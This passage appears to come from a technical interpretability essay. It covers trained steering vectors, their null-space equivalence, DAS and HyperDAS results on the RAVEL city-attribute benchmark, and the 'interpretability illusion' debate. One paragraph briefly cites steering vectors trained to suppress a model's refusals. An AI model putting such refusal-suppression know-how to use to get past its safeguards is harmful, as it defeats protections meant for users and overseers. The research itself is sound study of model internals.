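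The averages of the vectors don't quite fit this reply. Averaging keeps the component along d and cancels much of the rest, so an average should still produce code, but the average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal. An average of n perpendicular vectors of equal length is √n times shorter than each of them, and the averages did produce code after the researcher restored the length. The effect evidently depended on the total length as well as the component along d, which a purely linear explanation doesn't predict.

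Another reply was that the vectors' effects converge later in the network. The layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear, so they can turn perpendicular inputs into similar outputs, and the training explicitly optimized for such inputs. A reader checked this on a harmless prompt about feeding a cat. The code vectors produced layer 16 activations with high cosine similarity to one another, while random vectors gave low similarity. Activations from the last vectors in the series, which often failed to produce code, were also less similar to those from the first. The new prompt made this a fairer test, because the training had required the activations to match on the original prompt.

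Perpendicular vectors don't always work equally well. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that make a model better at mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one vector at layer 14 raised the average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 40.0%. They then trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither worked as well.

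The two-number example suggests a reason. Sinii and colleagues started their vectors at zero. Plain gradient descent moves only in directions that affect the output, so from (0, 0) it reaches (1, 1), the only solution with no other solution perpendicular to it. Their optimizer, Adam, follows the gradient less strictly, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Changing the example, the method or the seed

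Training can produce different vectors even when nothing forces them apart. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes work in which Dunefsky and Cohan trained each steering vector on one example. Across several settings, vectors trained on different examples had very low cosine similarity. They also interpolated between two vectors that suppress refusals and found that the training error didn't rise along the way, a result they report only for that setting. The linear example predicts this, since every point between (2, 0) and (0, 2) also raises the log-odds by 2.

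The method used to find a vector also affects its direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares trained vectors with difference-in-means vectors on three models. They were almost perpendicular, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04, but behaved comparably. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares several methods that imitate the effect of a prompt. Methods that train vectors for all layers at once produced dissimilar vectors, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched those from the prompt. The paper attributes this to joint training, which lets later layers influence each vector. Methods that train a vector for a single layer produced more similar vectors, but these were nearly perpendicular to the jointly trained ones.

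Changing only the random seed can produce different vectors, as with the codename vectors mentioned earlier. Some of this variation may come from stopping training too early. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studied a direction that predicts which of two responses people prefer. Directions trained with different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.82 before training converged and 0.9999 afterwards. The training objective penalises the direction's length, which favours one solution among those that fit equally well. Directions from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only 0.372, although they functioned similarly. Varying only the seed would therefore have made the direction seem almost unique.

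Two other studies compare whole sets of learned directions:

- *Invariant Atoms* (2026) reports five training runs on each of seven models. After matching the directions between runs, the average cosine was between 0.66 and 0.77, while the similarity of the subspaces they spanned was between 0.81 and 0.89. The runs may therefore agree on a subspace more than on the directions within it. They all started from the same directions, so the agreement could be lower with independent starts.
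- *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds. With 512 directions, 91.8% had a match in the other run, but with 32,768 directions only 54.5% did.

Differences in means don't depend on a random seed, and they are stable when computed from enough text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations. For most of its 36 datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. But this stability doesn't make the vector unique, because the formula always gives the same member of a family of equivalent vectors, including any component that the later layers ignore.

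### What scattered and tight groups can mean

A model may have a common representation of country even if the country vectors from several training runs are scattered across a plot. In the two-number example, the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3) look unrelated, but removing their components along (1, −1), which have no effect, turns all three into (1, 1). A low silhouette score or a low cosine within a group therefore can't show that an attribute lacks a common representation.

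A tight cluster is also ambiguous. If every run starts at (0, 0), gradient descent will always end at (1, 1), so the vectors will form a perfect cluster. If the runs start at random points, the vectors will scatter along the line v₁ + v₂ = 2. The model and task are the same, so the difference in tightness comes entirely from the optimizer and its starting point. A penalty on length has a similar effect, because it pulls every run towards the shortest solution.

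The gap between two groups can be misleading too. Country and language vectors that work must differ in some way that affects the later layers, but that difference may be small. If a hypernetwork also adds a component that has no effect on those layers, and that component varies by instruction, PCA may mostly show that component. Reflection vectors have the same problem, even after allowing for sign and scale and comparing the subspaces they select, because two subspaces can differ in directions that don't affect the answer.

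### Comparing downstream effects

To address this, researchers can compare the vectors' effects on the model as well as the vectors themselves. *MetaSteer* averages the change that each vector causes at the last layer over the same new prompts, and the same can be done at earlier layers and for the output scores. Researchers can then apply the cosines, silhouettes and permutation tests used for the vectors to these average changes. The vectors' strengths should be set to give equal success on the targeted attribute, since equivalent vectors may need different lengths, as the code vectors did. Random vectors of the same length provide a baseline.

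A more direct way to check whether v and v′ are equivalent is to add only their difference, v′ − v. If the difference lies in the null space, adding it at small strengths should leave the output scores unchanged. At larger strengths the linear approximation may fail, so one has to compare the outputs under v with those under v′. The comparison should cover all the output scores and include questions about other attributes, because two vectors may both change Paris's country to Japan while only one also changes its language.

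Sinii and colleagues show that comparing vectors' downstream effects can reveal similarities that comparing the vectors directly can miss. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change caused by an early vector was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. By the final layer, however, the average changes caused by vectors from all layers except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The last layer's vector had a cosine of about 0.21 with the others. It worked largely by making "To" the first word of the answer, and adding that word to the prompt gave about 75% of its gain in accuracy.

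How much such a comparison can show depends on the layer. Near the output, all successful country vectors will look alike because they all raise the scores of country names, so a cluster there may show only that they work. Similarity at an earlier layer is more informative, but the vectors could still have produced it in different ways. Sinii and colleagues conclude that their vectors rely on different mechanisms at different layers, despite the similar changes at the end. If two vectors have the same effect on every prompt tested, their outputs can't show which of them, if either, lies along a direction that the model uses without steering.

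## Testing separation by intervening on the model

Whether country and language are separable is a causal question, so testing it requires changing something inside the model and looking at the answers. Huang and colleagues found a large gap between reading an attribute and controlling it. A linear classifier using Llama2-7B's activations at layer 7 identified the continent for 96% of cities that it hadn't seen in training. They also searched for the subspace that such classifiers depend on, by finding the directions whose removal makes a classifier fail. Swapping this subspace between unfamiliar cities changed the continent in the model's answer in only 21% of cases. The swaps were at layer 16, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model's answers evidently depended mostly on something else.

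### Results for country and language in 2024

DAS trains a subspace only to change the target attribute, so nothing discourages it from changing others too. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty for side effects. For a target attribute A, it minimises

L = L_Cause(A) + average of L_Iso(A*) over the other attributes A*

L_Cause is the usual DAS error, and L_Iso(A*) grows as the model assigns less probability to the base city's own value of A*. The table compares this method with others on cities not in the training data. All scores are percentages, averaged over the six attributes.

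| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on the activations | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| Subspace used by linear classifiers | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Single coordinates, multi-task training | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

The first two methods in the table have Disentangle scores below 50, the score for doing nothing, and the sparse autoencoder does only slightly better. Multi-task training raised the Iso score of DAS by 38.5 points but lowered its Cause score by 15.9. Similarly, larger subspaces generally changed the target more often but also caused more side effects.

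With ordinary DAS, swapping the subspace for any city attribute tended to change the continent and the timezone as well. Multi-task DAS largely prevented this, but it didn't resolve the entanglement of country with language or of latitude with longitude. The scores for country and language also depended on whether the test used new cities or new wordings of the prompts:

| Target | Method | New cities, Cause | New cities, Iso | New wordings, Cause | New wordings, Iso |
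|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 89.3 | 17.7 |
| Country | Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
| Language | DAS | 74.0 | 36.3 | 54.0 | 27.7 |
| Language | Multi-task DAS | 51.7 | 86.4 | 20.0 | 90.3 |

On new wordings, multi-task DAS changed the language in only one case in five. So although its Iso score was above 90, its Disentangle score was about 55, not much better than the score for not intervening at all.

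Separation improved with depth. In early layers, the country subspace that multi-task DAS found didn't work for unfamiliar cities. From layer 8 on, intervening on it changed the country fairly often, and its Iso score rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. Huang and colleagues intervened only at the last token of the city's name, and they point out that the model may distribute an attribute over several tokens or layers. The low scores for language therefore don't prove that Llama2-7B can't separate language from country.

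### HyperDAS on the same benchmark

Sun and colleagues later tested multi-task DAS and several versions of HyperDAS on Llama3-8B. The asymmetric version can read from one token of a city's name and write to another, while training encourages the symmetric version to use the same token for both. The table gives the scores for cities. The Disentangle scores are calculated from the other two columns.

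| Intervention | Training data | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (in theory) | – | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Multi-task DAS | Cities | 55.8 | 77.9 | 66.9 |
| HyperDAS, asymmetric | Cities | 70.8 | 93.9 | 82.4 |
| HyperDAS, asymmetric | All five entity types | 58.8 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | Cities | 76.9 | 90.9 | 83.9 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | All five entity types | 16.8 | 94.7 | 55.8 |

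The last version has the highest Iso score of the five trained methods, but it changed the targeted attribute in only one case in six. It mostly leaves the model's answers unchanged, so its Iso score alone overstates how well it separates attributes.

The symmetric version of HyperDAS has to read and write an attribute at the same location. Sun and colleagues reason that if a location stores an attribute, both operations should use it. When trained on cities, the symmetric version had a slightly higher Disentangle score than the asymmetric version, so HyperDAS doesn't need to read and write at different tokens to change a city's attributes. Over all five entity types, however, the asymmetric version averaged 84.7 and the symmetric version 76.9.

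HyperDAS's lead over multi-task DAS can't be credited to its subspaces alone. Multi-task DAS used one fixed subspace per attribute and always intervened at the last token of the name. HyperDAS could adapt the subspace to each pair of prompts and choose which tokens to intervene on. It also has more capacity to memorise the cities, all of which appeared in training.

The averages could also hide an entangled pair. Each target has five other attributes, so an intervention on language that always changed the country but none of the other four would still have an Iso score of 80. At an Iso score of 93.9, if all the side effects for each target fell on one other attribute, that attribute would change in about 30% of cases. So a claim that country and language are separable needs the scores for that pair in both directions.

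The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller et al., 2025) includes RAVEL among its tests of methods for locating variables inside a model. DAS did best on these tests, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than the activation's own coordinates. These results support training with interventions as a way to find effective subspaces, but they don't show whether the model uses those subspaces when nobody intervenes.

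### How a swap can create the effect it reports

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can change a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion and explain it with a tiny network. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output always equals its input.

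The third hidden number carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input, but the output does not depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so they call it dormant.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, with hidden numbers (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now swap along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant numbers:

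1. The base has a component of 1/√2 along v, and the source has 5/√2, so the difference is 4/√2.
2. Adding this multiple of v to the base adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

This swap produces the same output even though the third number is still 1. The disconnected number differed between the two inputs, and the swap used that difference to activate the dormant number. Swapping either number alone would not have changed the output. No input to the network produces (3, 2, 1), because the second number is always 0.

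The same could happen with cities. If one direction distinguishes Paris from Tokyo but doesn't affect the answer, and another normally doesn't vary but could raise the probability of "Japan", a combination of the two could look like the country direction. Makelov and colleagues show that this problem also occurs in subspaces with more than one dimension.

They then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed some milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work found that some attention heads, which move information between tokens, signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. Makelov and colleagues swapped activations between versions of a sentence with the two names in opposite order, to make the model choose the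 repeated name.

They used DAS to look for a single direction in the residual stream between these groups of heads. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. They also looked for a single direction in the hidden activation of an MLP between the same groups. An MLP is a small network within each layer. This activation has 3,072 numbers, which the MLP converts to 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the output. The earlier work had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

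The log-odds column in the table shows what share of the model's preference for the correct name the swap removed, on average. At 100%, the model would assign both names the same probability.

| What was swapped | Log-odds removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
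| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, yet swapping one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of this effect, as in the tiny network. In the residual stream, swapping the whole activation had a large effect, and the DAS direction kept most of its effect in the same check. Makelov and colleagues conclude that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. RAVEL and HyperDAS both intervene there, which makes the illusion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

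### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. Several of them had helped to develop DAS.

Wu and colleagues argue, among other things, that the check would also reject the third hidden number, which Makelov and colleagues consider the correct answer in the tiny network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap using only the second part changes the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change from 1 to 5.

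However, this calculation doesn't scale the second part to length 1, which a swap along its direction requires. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale it, and they expect this to make the apparent illusion larger. The calculation gives the opposite result. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is 5. The third number therefore passes the check, but so does the supposedly illusory direction, because removing its disconnected part leaves a multiple of the same (0, 2, 1). The check can't be used to distinguish the two in a network with a single output.

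Their more general argument doesn't depend on this calculation. Real inputs make activations vary in only some directions, and there is no reason for these to avoid the directions that have no effect on later layers. A direction that represents something the model uses may therefore have a disconnected part, so finding a disconnected part is not enough to dismiss the direction.

The two papers also describe the tiny network in a way that makes the disagreement clearer. Its output can be written as

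x − x + x

where the first x comes from the direction (1, 1, 0), the −x from (1, −1, 0) and the last x from the third hidden number. With a base input of 1, changing only the first term to 5 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and changing only the last gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in this network the distinction between the two routes is artificial, since rotating the coordinates exchanges their roles. In a real transformer, they argue, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains a meaningful pair of routes that cancel exactly.

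Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they take as a failure to find any structure. They report rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure log-odds because several components often contribute to one answer, and three components with an effect this large would be enough to flip it.

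The dispute matters little to someone who only wants to control the answer, because either route works. It matters more for the claim that a model keeps country and language apart without intervention. That claim requires directions along which ordinary activations vary and which later layers use, and the Cause and Iso scores alone can't establish that a direction meets both conditions.

### The flexibility of the method

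DAS can use only rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm. In an experiment with randomly initialised language models, such maps reached 100% accuracy on the task with Mary and John, even though the models couldn't solve it.

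An unrestricted map can act like a lookup table. Suppose every city has a different activation. The map can assign each activation a country code and a language code, whatever the activation contains. If we swap the country codes of two cities, the map can convert each new pair of codes into whichever activation produces the desired answer. The swap then succeeds because of what the map contains, so the result reveals very little about the model.

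HyperDAS lies between DAS and an unrestricted map. For any given example, it makes an ordinary swap in a linear subspace, but its subspace can depend on the prompts in a non-linear way. If w is the direction that the reflection brings into the subspace, the swap along it adds

(w · (h′ − h)) w

to the base activation h, where h′ is the source activation. The hypernetwork could learn to pick a w that both distinguishes the two cities and raises the probability of the source city's country. The variant without cross-attention can't tailor w to the cities in this way, and its Cause score was only 2.6 points lower. Tailoring is therefore probably not the main reason that HyperDAS can change attributes. But even a fixed subspace can contain a dormant route, as the DAS direction in GPT-2's MLP did.

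The mask, the sparsity loss and the one-to-one pairing of tokens protect HyperDAS against particular shortcuts, but none of them tests for a dormant route. One way to test for it is to swap the whole activation at the tokens HyperDAS selected. If swapping the whole activation rarely changes the country but swapping the subspace often does, the result resembles the one for the MLP in GPT-2. A modest advantage for the subspace would not be reason to suspect a dormant route, since the DAS direction in GPT-2's residual stream also did somewhat better than the whole activation.

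### Separation and steering over 36 datasets

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis published online in 2026, tests whether the geometry of activations predicts how well steering works. It uses 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, it computes a difference-in-means vector from 250 pairs of activations at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and tests the vector on 500 other questions.

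Here, separation means the separation of positive and negative examples of one behaviour, not of two attributes. The thesis projects both groups onto the line through their averages and computes

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[½(σ₊² + σ₋²)]

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the projections and σ₊² and σ₋² their variances. If the averages are at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups gives d′ = 4, while a standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1, with considerable overlap.

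In datasets with a higher d′, the steering vectors had larger effects on the log-odds between the two answers and pushed fewer questions in the wrong direction. About a third of all questions moved the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering also worked better when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions, which roughly means that the vectors for one behaviour formed a tight group.

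This is evidence that geometry can predict a vector's effect, but other results limit what we can infer from it. The thesis tested seven ways of writing the training prompts. Including an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour made the individual differences much more alike, yet no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others. The shared instruction probably produced much of the extra similarity. A tighter group therefore doesn't guarantee a better vector, even if steering tends to work better for datasets with tighter groups.

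When the thesis also projected the activations onto directions from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the positive and negative examples no longer overlapped, even for datasets that were hard to steer. This is unsurprising because the thesis fitted each direction to the same 1,000 activations it then projected, which are too few to prevent overfitting in 4,096 dimensions. The d′ values along the LDA directions didn't correlate significantly with those along the line between the averages. Separation along the steering direction is therefore more relevant to steering than separation along the direction that best divides the groups.

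The thesis measures success on the targeted behaviour, which corresponds to Cause. It has no equivalent of Iso, so it can't show whether well-separated examples produce vectors with fewer side effects.

### Proposed tests for the clusters

Four further tests could link the clusters of reflection vectors to what the vectors do. They are proposals, and Sun and colleagues report none of them. All require the trained hypernetwork, and their results should include Cause and Iso for each pair of attributes.

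A researcher can replace each reflection vector with its cluster's mean while keeping the tokens that HyperDAS selected for each example. All country examples then use one vector, all language examples use another, and so on. A reflection doesn't depend on its vector's sign or length, so the mean should be the leading eigenvector of the average of vvᵀ/(vᵀv). The researcher can then repeat the test with one mean vector for all six attributes.

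- If the cluster means preserve the scores but the overall mean lowers them, the differences between clusters matter for separating the attributes.
- If the overall mean works equally well, those differences have no important function. All attributes then use the same subspace, so the choice of tokens must separate them.
- If the cluster means lower the scores, the variation within clusters matters, although it looks like noise in the plot.

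The variant without cross-attention suggests that Cause might hold up better than Iso. But Sun and colleagues trained that variant separately, and it also had less information for choosing tokens.

One test of separation is a country intervention with Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source. HyperDAS selects the tokens for country, but the experimenter replaces the country vector with the mean vector of the language cluster, then asks the model for both country and language.

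| Country answer | Language answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| France | Japanese | The vector determines which attribute changes |
| Japan | French | The tokens determine it, and the vector matters little |
| Japan | Japanese | The swapped subspace carries both attributes, or later layers infer one from the other |
| France | French | The language vector doesn't work with these tokens |

The first outcome, together with its reverse for a country vector in a language intervention, would be the strongest evidence that the clusters have a function. A useful baseline is a random vector whose cosine similarity to the country mean matches that of the language mean. If this vector also stops the country from changing, the failure isn't specific to language. The second and third outcomes are real possibilities because the two subspaces share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions.

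One test is to keep the reflection vectors but intervene at the same token position for every attribute, the last token of both city names. If the scores don't fall, the subspaces are enough to separate the attributes. If Iso falls, part of the separation came from the choice of tokens. If Cause falls, the asymmetric version may just be writing to a token it wasn't trained to use, so the test should also include the symmetric version or a hypernetwork retrained with fixed tokens. Multi-task DAS already achieves some separation at a fixed token, so it is the natural baseline.

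**Tests on cities and attributes left out of training can show whether the hypernetwork generalises.** RAVEL splits its cities into half for training and a quarter each for development and testing. A large drop in performance on the new cities would suggest that the hypernetwork had memorised the old ones. If the vectors for new cities still formed tidy clusters despite the drop, the clusters would reflect the instruction more than the vectors' ability to change an answer. New wordings need a separate test, because multi-task DAS did much worse on them for the language attribute.

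HyperDAS takes a description as input, so it can be tested on a new attribute, whereas DAS needs training for each attribute. One could leave latitude out of the training data and then ask HyperDAS to change it. If latitude changes and longitude doesn't, HyperDAS has learned something general about how descriptions relate to the model's activations. If the new vectors join the longitude cluster and change longitude instead, HyperDAS has probably followed the similarity between the words "latitude" and "longitude". If neither changes, HyperDAS has failed to generalise, but Llama3-8B might still represent latitude and longitude separately.
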